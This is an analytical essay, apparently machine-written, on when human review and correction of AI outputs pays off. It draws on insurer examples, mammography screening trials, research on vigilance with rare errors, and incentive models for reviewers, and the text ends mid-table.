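# Returns to human correction of AI systems as deployment grows

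## What a human correction is worth, and what "returns" means

People correct the work of AI systems in many trades. A translator repairs a machine's draft, a programmer rewrites a function that a coding assistant got wrong, and a doctor overrules a program's reading of a scan. Workers who help train AI models mark which of two answers is better. These corrections take time that people could spend on something else, so their benefit has to be weighed against that time. As AI systems improve and more people use them every month, does one more careful correction become worth more or less?

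There is a good case that human corrections are worth less as AI systems improve. A better system makes fewer mistakes, so a person reading its output finds less to fix and may eventually start making it worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people working with AI, relies here on Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments. When the human was better at the task than the AI, the two together beat the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Most of those experiments used simple classifiers that predate today's language models, and their results varied widely, so the exact sizes may not carry over. But a trial by Goh and colleagues with a language model, GPT-4, fits the pattern. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored a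 median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The physicians were consulting the model rather than correcting a finished answer, but they were free to take its diagnosis and mostly ended up with something worse.

There is also a good case that human corrections become worth more as deployment grows. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which the cost of having a machine do a task keeps falling, while the cost of having a person check the result stays tied to human time. Checking then limits how much machine output anyone can rely on, and it becomes more valuable because it is scarce. They argue that chat, images and short pieces of code were adopted first because a person can judge them in seconds, which isn't possible for longer jobs with higher stakes. The paper is theoretical, and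 its central claim is a prediction.

These two cases overlap little. The experiments test whether a person improves a single decision, while the model covers a whole economy in which output grows and the stock of human hours stays roughly fixed. Both could be right, depending on what people correct and what "worth" means.

### What a person corrects

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an insurer's AI system answers 1 million customer letters a month. A clerk reads one of the replies, sees that the AI has quoted the wrong deductible, and types in the right amount. This is a correction, which means that a person finds a fault in what an AI system did and fixes it precisely enough to put the right answer on record. Marking the reply "unhelpful" would not count. Reading the reply to check for faults is review, and the insurer pays for it whether or not the clerk finds any.

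If the clerk only fixes the letter and sends it, she has made an output correction, which gives one customer the right figure and has no further benefit. Suppose she also notices that the AI keeps taking deductibles from last year's table, and a colleague changes the AI's instructions. That is a system correction, a change to the model, its training data or its instructions, and it affects every later letter. Its value depends on how many letters the AI has yet to write, while the value of fixing a single letter does not.

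Human judgements are also useful for measurement. If a clerk reads a random sample of letters and marks each one right or wrong, the insurer learns roughly how often its AI fails, even though the clerk hasn't fixed anything. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on human oversight of language models, points out that even if AI raters took over scoring answers in training, developers might still need human judgements to train and evaluate those raters, as they do today.

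When a clerk corrects a deductible, the same work can give the customer the right figure, add an example to the training data and add an error to the month's count. The correction has a different value for each use.

### The value of one review

Output correction is the simplest case, and four numbers are enough to calculate its value. Suppose that 2% of the AI's letters contain an error (the error rate, p). A clerk who reads a wrong letter catches and corrects the error 80% of the time (the detection rate, d). A wrong letter that nobody catches costs the insurer an average of $1,000 in refunds, complaints and lost customers (the loss per error, L). Each review costs $5 of a clerk's time (the review cost, c).

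A review pays off only if the letter is wrong and the clerk notices. That happens with probability p × d, or 1.6%, and it saves L when it does. The insurer pays c every time. So the net value of reviewing one letter is:

p × d × L − c = 0.02 × 0.8 × $1,000 − $5 = $11

The $11 is an average across all reviews, most of which fix nothing. A clerk reads an average of 62.5 letters for each error she fixes, which costs $312.50 and saves $1,000. If clerks read all million letters, they catch 16,000 of the 20,000 wrong ones, and the insurer spends $5 million to avoid $16 million in losses.

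In this set-up all letters look alike, so the millionth review is worth as much as the first. Real letters differ in risk, and an insurer that could identify the risky ones would send those to its clerks first, a practice known as selective review. The marginal return, meaning the value added by one more review, would then be lower than the average return, because the clerks would already have reviewed the riskiest letters. Someone deciding whether to hire another clerk needs to know the marginal return.

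The formula also assumes that clerks never spoil a good letter. Suppose instead that a clerk wrongly "corrects" one in every hundred letters that were right, and that each of these mistakes also costs $1,000. Since 98% of letters are right before review, this reduces the value of each review by 0.98 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $9.80, from $11 to $1.20. If the AI's error rate then halves, each review loses close to $7. This is one way a person can subtract value from a system that is better at the task than they are, as in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Below, the clerks are careful enough for the simple formula to hold.

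### Four meanings of "returns"

"Returns to correction" can refer to at least four quantities, and any of them can rise while another falls.

- The value of one more review is $11 for the insurer. If the AI's error rate halves to 1%, it drops to $3, although each error that a clerk does catch still saves $1,000.
- The value of one error fixed is that $1,000, before the cost of finding it. It can go up while reviews lose value: if a better AI errs on only 0.5% of letters, but these are the ones about large claims and cost $2,000 each, a fix is worth twice as much as before and a review is again worth only $3.
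- The total hours of correction demanded depend on how many reviews are worth doing and how long each one takes, so an insurer with three times the letters and half the error rate wants three times the clerk hours, at $3 of value per review where it used to get $11.
- The pay of those who correct depends on how many people can do the work, so hours could triple with no effect on wages if any careful reader will do.

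The pay for a review can also rise while its value falls. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are very costly, cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that a firm has to pay its supervisors more to keep them vigilant as its AI gets more accurate. Each review then costs more and finds fewer errors.

There is little field data on pay so far. Margondai and colleagues describe a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who used payroll records for 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces. Two years after AI chatbots arrived, the chatbots had made no clear difference to pay or working hours in any of the eleven exposed occupations they studied. The records cover everyone in those occupations, whether or not they check AI output, so a rise in pay for a small group of skilled checkers could easily disappear in the average. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, also cited in the review,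 argued earlier that when the price of prediction falls, human judgement becomes more valuable in some tasks and less valuable in others, which suggests that a single answer for all workers is unlikely.

Separating the four meanings resolves much of the conflict between the two opening cases. The experiments on people and AI bear on the value of one more review, while Catalini and colleagues predict a shortage of checking hours and high rewards for those who can supply them. The value of one more review can fall while those rewards rise.

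### Growth in volume and growth in capability

The number of letters, N, does not appear in the formula. If the insurer's business triples and its AI gets no better or worse, one review is still worth $11, and there are three times as many reviews to do. Improving the AI's base capability, meaning how well it does the work before anyone corrects it, changes the value of a review because it lowers p. These two kinds of growth therefore affect the clerk differently, though people often treat both as "AI progress".

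*Flow-by-Flow* has a neat example of the two together. AI-assisted development triples the number of applications that reach a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Three times one half is 1.5, so the agency approves half as many harmful applications again as it did before, though each single review has become more accurate. The same two changes do this to the insurer:

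| Case | Letters a month | Wrong letters | Value of one review | Net value of reviewing every letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 20,000 | $11 | $11 million |
| Volume triples | 3 million | 60,000 | $11 | $33 million |
| Error rate halves | 1 million | 10,000 | $3 | $3 million |
| Both | 3 million | 30,000 | $3 | $9 million |

In the bottom row, the insurer has more wrong letters than it started with, and its clerks prevent more damage than before ($24 million against $16 million), yet the net gain is smaller because they now read three million letters. If the error rate falls a bit further, reading every letter will cost more than it saves.

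The table holds d, L and c constant, but better AI may change them too. Firms give harder work to systems they trust, and mistakes in that work cost more and take longer to check for, which raises both L and c. Reviewers who rarely see an error may also get worse at spotting one, which would lower d. How p changes relative to d, L and c matters more than whether AI improves in general.

Both kinds of growth are currently fast. For volume, the most public figure is the number of people who use ChatGPT. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists OpenAI's announcements of 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September and October 2026, a 50% rise in about a year. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed more than 100 million paying customers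 at a briefing on December 2. N is a count of outputs, not people, and could grow faster than these figures because OpenAI now also sells personal agents, "dots", that stay on all day and act without a prompt, so one user may account for far more output than before.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, measures AI capability by combining scores from many tests into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on it, and Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee's analysis for Epoch, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166. A Globaia chart that draws on the same index shows Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. Epoch refits the scale whenever it adds models, so the gap between 166 and 174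 may be off by a few points.

The formula requires an error rate, which developers publish only occasionally, and a capability index is not one. When OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-priced model, in October 2026, it reported that errors on one of its internal tests had fallen from 53.6% for the previous version to 16.7%, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. If that drop and the growth in ChatGPT users described one service with a constant number of outputs per user, its total errors would have fallen by about half. In the review agency's case, total errors rose by half. Whether total errors rise or fall depends on whether output grows faster than the error rate falls, and there is no reason to expect the same result in every line of work.

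The insurer would also be unwise to use OpenAI's 16.7%, or any other test result, as its own p. Margondai and colleagues list reasons why such results overstate how well a system performs in real use: models have sometimes seen the test questions in training, companies often grade their own products, and an impressive test score can fall well short of the reliability that paid work requires. To find its own p, the insurer has to pay people to read a sample of its own letters.

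## Whether to check an output when errors become rare

Once the insurer has read a sample of its own letters and knows its error rate, it can decide whether clerks should read the rest. A review is worth p × d × L − c, which is above zero only if

p > c / (d × L)

With the figures used so far, the right-hand side is $5 / (0.8 × $1,000), or 0.625%, so a review pays for itself if more than one letter in 160 is wrong. At the starting error rate of 2%, a review gains $11 on average. Suppose a better model then cuts the error rate to 0.5%. A review now prevents $4 of damage on average and still costs $5, so it loses $1. The insurer would lose $1 million a month if clerks read all million letters, even though they are as careful as before.

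### The all-or-none rule

Factories face the same problem with incoming parts. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to manufacturers, compared the cost of inspecting one part (k1) with the cost of letting a defective part into the product (k2), which workers later have to take apart and repair. The factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above k1/k2, and none if it is below. Deming assumed that inspection finds every defect, which for the insurer would mean d = 1 and a threshold of 0.5%.

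It may seem odd that reading half the letters is never the cheapest choice. Suppose clerks read a randomly chosen fraction f of the N letters. The insurer's net gain is then

f × N × (p × d × L − c)

The part in brackets does not depend on f. If it is positive, each extra letter read adds to the gain, so f should be 1. If it is negative, each extra letter read adds to the loss, so f should be 0.

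The rule only works if the error rate is steady enough for last month's figure to predict next month's. Deming recommended no inspection when even the worst batch would fall below the threshold, and full inspection when even the best batch would be above it. When some batches would fall below the threshold and others above it, the answer is less clear. Losses also have to add up, so that ten errors costing $1,000 each are as bad as one costing $10,000, which makes the rule a poor guide for a firm that a single bad letter could bankrupt. The detection rate has to stay as high when errors become rare, which is doubtful. The firm must also have no way of telling a risky letter from a safe one.

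The insurer doesn't need to know p and d separately. A review pays for itself if the chance that it leads to a real fix is above c/L, which is 1 in 200 here. At an error rate of 0.5%, clerks fix 1 letter in 250. To tell 1 in 250 from 1 in 200 with about 95% confidence, they have to read roughly 16,000 letters. That costs $80,000, and the errors they catch save about $64,000, so the net cost of finding out whether the insurer is wasting $1 million a month is about $16,000. A firm that has rightly stopped reviewing should therefore still read a random sample occasionally, in case the error rate has gone back up.

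Clerks who sometimes spoil good letters raise the threshold a lot. If s is the share of correct letters that a clerk wrongly changes, and each such mistake also costs L, a review pays only if

p > (c/L + s) / (d + s)

For a clerk who spoils one good letter in a hundred, this threshold is 1.85%, about three times the original. If c is zero, the threshold is still 1.23%, so below that error rate the clerk does more harm than good even if she works for free.

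### Reading only the risky letters

Most firms can tell, to some degree, which letters are more likely to contain errors. Suppose the AI attaches a confidence score to each letter, and the 10% of letters with the lowest scores contain 60% of the errors. At an overall error rate of 0.5%, the insurer has 5,000 wrong letters a month, and 3,000 of them are among the 100,000 lowest-scoring letters. The error rate in that group is 3%, so reviewing a letter in it is worth 0.03 × 0.8 × $1,000 − $5 = $19 on average. The other 900,000 letters have an error rate of 0.22%, and reviewing one of them loses $3.22 on average.

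If clerks read only the flagged letters, the insurer gains $1.9 million a month, whereas reading every letter would lose it $1 million. It still sends out 2,600 wrong letters, including 2,000 that nobody reads and 600 that the clerks miss. Catching most of those 2,000 would cost $4.5 million in clerk time and save only $1.6 million.

The threshold now applies to each letter separately. A clerk should read a letter if its chance of error times its potential loss is above c/d, or $6.25. Letters can meet this test even when the AI's confidence in them is high. If a letter about a large claim has only a 0.1% chance of error but an error would cost $40,000, the expected loss is $40, so a review is well worth it.

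Selective review only postpones the point at which checking stops being worthwhile. The flagged letters are wrong six times as often as the average letter, so their error rate stays above the break-even rate of 0.625% until the overall error rate drops to about 0.1%. After that, the insurer should stop reading the flagged letters too, unless it has a score that better predicts which letters are wrong.

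This works only if the confidence scores are informative. Ideally they are also calibrated, meaning that letters marked "97% sure" are right about 97% of the time. If the scores only ranked the letters correctly, the insurer would know which to read first but not where to stop. Language models have a poor record of producing such scores. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which models mostly reported confidence between 80% and 100%, whether or not they were right. Newer models may do better. If the scores are useless, though, the flagged letters are just a random tenth of the total, and a review again loses $1.

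The reviewer also has to be good at catching the errors the AI makes. If a letter confuses the AI because the policy is badly worded, it may well confuse the clerk too. In the example, if the clerk catches only 40% of the errors in flagged letters instead of 80%, a review is worth $7 instead of $19. If the clerk catches fewer than about 17%, reviewing even these letters loses money.

### How much output people still have to inspect

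In *The Checking Problem* (2026), independent researcher Ahuja measured how much confidence scores reduce checking. Ahuja gave four AI models six kinds of financial paperwork tasks, including copying fields out of fund documents, screening names against a list and checking whether an account balance adds up. Each model did the work in three ways. In the first version, it only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a source passage and state its confidence for each item. In the third, it did all of this, then reread and corrected its output.

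Ahuja assumed that a reviewer starts with the items the model is least sure of and stops once no more than 1% of all items are still wrong. To avoid hindsight, Ahuja chose the stopping point using half the cases and tested it on the other half, as a firm would use a pilot to set its rules for live work.

| Version | Items correct | Share a person must inspect | Set-ups that stayed within the 1% limit | Time per run |
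|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Sources and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Sources, confidence and self-check | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Halving the inspection saves a lot of work, but I would treat it as an upper estimate. The plain version is counted as needing 100% inspection because it gives no confidence score to sort by. But at its average error rate of 3.8%, a reviewer who checked a random 75% of the items would also leave about 1% wrong, so the fairer comparison may be 75% against 49%.

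The 44% for self-checking looks even weaker. The self-checking version broke the error limit, and by the paper's own counts the second version did too, in three of 20 set-ups, though Ahuja says only the self-checking version did. With perfect hindsight, the self-checking version would have needed 47% of its items inspected. Its 44% is below this supposed minimum, probably because it let too many errors through.

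The confidence scores were only slightly informative. When a correct item and a wrong item were picked at random, the correct one had the higher confidence score about 63% of the time in the second version and 65% in the third, where chance would give 50%. On summaries of real fund filings, the figure was 52%. The insurer's invented score, with 60% of errors in 10% of letters, would get about 75% on the same measure (counting ties as half), so the example above is more optimistic than Ahuja's results.

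The type of work mattered more than the model version. Every model copied fields out of documents without error, so by Ahuja's standard nobody needs to check that work. Account balance checks were correct only 80% of the time. An office that used one inspection rule for both tasks would waste time inspecting the copied fields and might let through too many errors in the balance checks.

Ahuja conducted this small study alone, and most of the documents were synthetic and tidier than real ones. One of the answer keys was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third appeared perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. A human reviewer prone to that mistake would have approved the third model's answer and replaced the two correct answers with wrong ones.

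### Mammograms: one reader or two

The largest trial of selective review comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI program could pick out the ones that need a second reader. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In the AI group, the program gave each examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of examinations. The program also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or higher, and radiologists turned on these marks after first reading the images themselves.

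Radiologists in the AI group made 44.2% fewer readings than those in the standard group (61,248 against 109,692). They also found more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0), with almost the same number of false alarms (772 against 765).

A higher detection rate isn't automatically good, because some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, since the ratio of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. But the upper end of that range is below the 20% increase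 that the researchers had set as their limit. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Many Swedish regions have already started to use the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women allows a rough estimate of what one more reading is worth at each risk level. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, counted the cancers that radiologists found at each score. They also assumed that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, which gives the last column here:

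| AI risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer | Radiologist time per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 | about 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | about 4 hours |
| 10 (two readers) | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | about half an hour |

Radiologists did three-quarters of their first readings in the bottom group and found six cancers there. Whether finding one cancer justifies 100 hours of a specialist's time depends on how much a health service values finding it early. The small number of cancers helps explain why removing the second reader from this group did no measurable harm.

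Unlike a confidence score, a risk score ranks how likely a woman is to have cancer, not how likely the AI is to be wrong. The radiologists also made every final decision, so they mostly weren't correcting finished AI outputs. They came closest with the 490 examinations that the AI marked as "extra high risk". Their instructions were to call these women back unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back 189, of whom 136 had cancer. If the clinic had called back all 490 automatically, it would have called back 354 women with no cancer found at screening, instead of 53. Some of the women they didn't call back might have had a cancer that nobody spotted. Human review was very valuable here because the AI's alarms were mostly wrong, though its low scores were almost always right.

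The trial can't separate the effect of assigning readers by risk from the effect of showing them the AI's scores and marks. The marks may have contributed more to the extra cancers found than the assignment did. Radiologists who see a low score may also look less carefully, which would make the low-risk group appear to have fewer cancers than it does. The AI group had no more interval cancers than the other group, which is some reassurance on this point.

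A Spanish trial went further and left the low-risk examinations unread. It compared screening with and without AI in the same 31,301 women, and the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening*. The trial's abstract on cancer.fr gives a detection rate of 7.3 per 1,000 with AI and 6.3 without. The number of women called back rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's limit. Since detections rose by about the same percentage, a woman called back was about as likely to have cancer as before. So it may be acceptable for no human to read low-risk images, though more women would be called back.

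### When the reviewer is weaker than the AI

Unlike the evidence above, another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, helps estimate how much a radiologist adds to an AI that can read mammograms about as well as a radiologist can. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, reports that AI plus one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore increased detection by about 6%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true gain could be smaller or even zero.

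Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis found a gain from combining people with AI when the human was stronger and a loss when the AI was stronger. It also contains two averages that people often confuse. According to Margondai and colleagues, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The first average is relevant to a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system, and the second to a hospital that already has one and is deciding whether a doctor should check its answers.

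The meta-analysis doesn't explain why people make a better system worse, but Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz investigated this in experiments with radiologists, published in 2023. Giving the radiologists AI predictions did not improve their average performance. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view and treated it as independent evidence, even though it was partly based on the same image.

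The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, is easy to make. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and that a certain shadow on an X-ray is four times as likely in patients who have it as in patients who don't. A doctor who sees the shadow should raise her estimate from 10% to 31%. The AI then flags the image as suspicious because of the same shadow. This gives her no new information, but if she treats it as a second piece of evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and gets 64%. She may then treat a patient who probably isn't ill.

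Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a theory around this mistake. They write the value of a source of information as v, the amount by which it could reduce the expected loss from a decision if someone used it perfectly. If H is what the human knows and A is what the AI reports, the AI adds

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

to what the human already had. The real benefit is this amount minus a penalty for using the AI's report badly. When the penalty is larger, the AI's help makes the human worse.

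The size of the penalty depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the human already has. With little overlap, people with AI do better than either alone until the AI becomes so good that it should decide by itself. With moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm because people double-count the shared information, a better one helps, and a very good one should again decide by itself. With high overlap, the best arrangement goes straight from human alone to AI alone. In this model, AI alone always does best eventually if the AI keeps improving and people never learn to use its reports better. The result depends heavily on that last assumption, which may not hold because people can be trained.

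For the insurer, the useful quantity is v(A, H) − v(A), the value of what the clerk knows that the AI doesn't. This gets close to zero as the AI improves if she only reads the same file the AI read, but it may stay large however good the AI becomes if she can phone the customer. A firm that wants its reviews to stay useful should probably spend less on telling clerks to be careful and more on giving them information the AI never had.

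Agarwal and colleagues concluded from their experiments that, unless radiologists can stop making these mistakes, each case should usually go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. In later work, from 2025, they developed a method for choosing which cases to automate and when to show people a prediction. The method doesn't need a detailed model of how people think, but Amin and colleagues object that it relies on an assumption that usually fails when the human and the AI share evidence. The two groups disagree about how to divide up the cases, but neither recommends that a person check everything.

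In MASAI, radiologists who saw the AI's scores did better than pairs of radiologists who didn't, so showing people AI predictions isn't always a mistake. But the trial had no AI-only group, so it doesn't show whether those radiologists also did better than the AI would have done alone.

### When each error costs more

So far the loss per error, L, has stayed at $1,000 while the error rate, p, fell, but L is likely to rise if the insurer gives a better AI bigger jobs. If the detection rate and review cost stay the same, a review becomes more valuable whenever L grows by a larger factor than p shrinks. For example, if p falls to a quarter of its earlier level, L must more than quadruple for a review to become more valuable.

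Tasks don't have to grow that much for this to happen, because longer tasks also contain more chances to go wrong. Suppose each letter takes the AI ten steps, with a 0.2% chance of error at each step, which gives the original error rate of about 2%. A better AI cuts the chance per step to 0.05%. Assume that the loss per error and the review cost both grow in proportion to the length of the task:

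- If the AI keeps writing ordinary letters, p falls to 0.5% and a review loses $1.
- If the insurer gives it jobs twice as long, p is 1%, an error costs $2,000 and a review costs $10. The review gains $6.
- If the jobs are four times as long, p is back at 2%, an error costs $4,000 and a review costs $20. The review gains $44, four times as much as before the AI improved.

p × L grows with the square of the task's length. The assumption about review cost is the weak point. If a job four times as long takes more than about 13 times as long to check, reviewing it loses money again.

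There is good evidence that AI systems can handle longer tasks. Margondai and colleagues cite measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, showing that the length of tasks models complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Ord's analysis of the same data suggests that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are about a quarter as long. Both measures hold the error rate fixed, at 50% and 20% respectively, and track progress by task length. A firm that always gave AI the longest tasks it could complete at a fixed success rate would never see its error rate fall. Most firms are presumably more cautious, and METR's figures don't show what work they hand over or what an uncaught mistake costs them.

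Ahuja's results show that harder work can quickly undo an improvement in p. Models that made no errors copying fields got about a fifth of the items wrong when checking account balances. An office that moves the same AI from copying fields to checking balances goes from needing no review to needing a lot of it.

Losses per error didn't rise in MASAI, the one place with good records. The interval cancers in the AI group were, if anything, less dangerous than those in the standard group. Gommers and colleagues counted 38 large tumours in the AI group against 48 in the standard group, and 43 cancers of the more aggressive types against 59. They present these small numbers only as a description. The AI's task also stayed the same throughout, so MASAI can't show how losses per error change when a firm gives its AI a bigger job.

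## Keeping reviewers attentive when the AI is nearly always right

The insurer's break-even rule is based on a review costing $5 a letter and a clerk catching 80% of wrong letters, whether one letter in 50 is wrong or one in 1,000. Neither figure is likely to hold as the AI improves, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and a firm has to pay more to keep reviewers attentive. The value of a review can therefore fall by more than the drop in the AI's error rate alone would suggest.

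### Rare errors are easier to miss

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people search pictures for a target. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked at pictures of overlapping, half-transparent objects and said whether a tool was among them. When tools became rare, the volunteers missed a far larger share of them and gave up sooner on pictures without one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

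Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single three-hour session, where half showed cancer. Of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, seven were found by all six radiologists in that session.

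A third set of results comes from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players missed most of them.

| Searchers | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
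|---|---|---|
| Volunteers looking for tools (Wolfe and colleagues) | 7% (tool in 50% of pictures) | 30% (tool in 1%) |
| Radiologists looking for cancer (Evans and colleagues) | 12% (cancer in 50% of cases) | 30% (cancer in about 1%) |
| Players of Airport Scanner (Association for Psychological Science) | 8% (items seen more than 1% of the time) | 73% (items seen less than 0.15% of the time) |

The game results suggest that it matters how often each kind of target appears, not only how often any target appears. This is bad news for the insurer, because developers will probably fix an AI's most common errors first. The remaining errors may then be of many kinds, each of which a clerk has hardly ever seen.

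*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the explanation that people miss rare targets because they want more evidence before reporting one. When targets became rare, their threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from harmless objects changed by only 0.13, which could easily be chance. As far as the data could show, professionals were no less prone to the shift than novices. The 1.8 figure may be too high, because small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

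A higher bar for changing a letter can be sensible. Suppose a letter looks slightly off, and wrong letters look this way 50 times as often as correct ones. If 2% of all letters are wrong, this one has about a 50% chance of being wrong. If 0.5% are wrong, the chance is only 20%. A clerk who had to decide on the spot should change the letter in the first case and leave it alone in the second. She would miss more errors that way but spoil fewer good letters. However, a clerk can usually look up the policy, and a 20% chance of a $1,000 mistake is worth a few minutes of checking. The harm comes from letting doubtful letters go without looking anything up.

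A higher threshold for flagging cancer probably doesn't explain all the cancers that the radiologists missed. Their false alarm rate fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic. If the threshold were the only thing that changed, the standard statistical model implies that the rate would have fallen to about 10%. This estimate is rough because it rests on 50 healthy cases, but haste or interruptions in the clinic may account for some of the difference. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, though they doubt that radiologists try less hard with real patients.

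The size of the effect for the insurer is unclear, though its direction is more likely to carry over. Caruso and colleagues found a bigger shift in experiments that told people after every picture whether they had been right. Clerks may hear about a missed error weeks later or never, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect for them. None of the pooled experiments tested rates below 1%, the range that matters most for a good AI. They also used pictures, and reading a letter for a wrong deductible is a different task.

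### Relying on the AI

In the picture experiments, people searched by themselves. A reviewer of AI output also knows that a usually reliable system has already done the work, which gives her another reason to look less carefully. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem, mainly in industrial control rooms, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate whatever they can and leave a person to watch for failures. But according to Bainbridge, even a motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

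Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications for mathematical ability, and gave some of them a better AI than others. According to Ethan Mollick's account, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, the recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy and careless, and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

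Collins's title raises the fair question of whether it might be better for the human to be "asleep at the wheel". A recruiter who accepts every recommendation does exactly as well as the AI alone. So if recruiters with the better AI did worse than recruiters without any, either that AI was worse than an unaided recruiter, or the recruiters using it overruled it in the wrong places. Laziness alone explains the result only in the first case.

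Other recent work also finds that people make less effort when an AI helps them, though little of it measures how many errors they catch. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people worked less hard when the AI was confident. They still gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. So people can both check an AI too little and trust it too little. Kosmyna and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who used a language model from the start of a writing task showed less brain activity than people who first worked alone. That may reflect lower effort, but it doesn't show how many wrong letters a clerk at the insurer would miss.

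Managers may respond the same way. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an analysis by Lu and Tomlin in which managers put less work into their own sales forecasts once they have a machine's forecast. This can be reasonable if the machine is good, but workers who overrate it will cut back too far.

### Paying for attention

The insurer could try paying its clerks to concentrate. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* compared the effects of reward and target frequency. People found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned more than others, but how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than how much it paid.

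A firm also has trouble deciding what to pay for, because it can't see how hard a reviewer is concentrating. If it pays for correct results and the AI is nearly always right, the reviewer gets nearly all the money without checking the AI's work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm may sensibly respond by delaying a better AI, running the AI without supervision, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

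Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, work out how fast the cost grows. In the simplest version of their model, a reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1. She catches an AI error with probability e, so her effort is also her detection rate. This effort costs her e²/2, and the firm pays a reward R for every output that ends up correct. An output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and she misses it, so her expected gain per output is

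R × (1 − p × (1 − e)) − e²/2

A little more effort raises her expected pay at the rate R × p and her cost at the rate e. She therefore stops at e = R × p. To get an effort of 0.5, the firm has to set R at 0.5/p:

| AI error rate | Reward per correct output | Expected pay at effort 0.5 | Expected pay at zero effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 |
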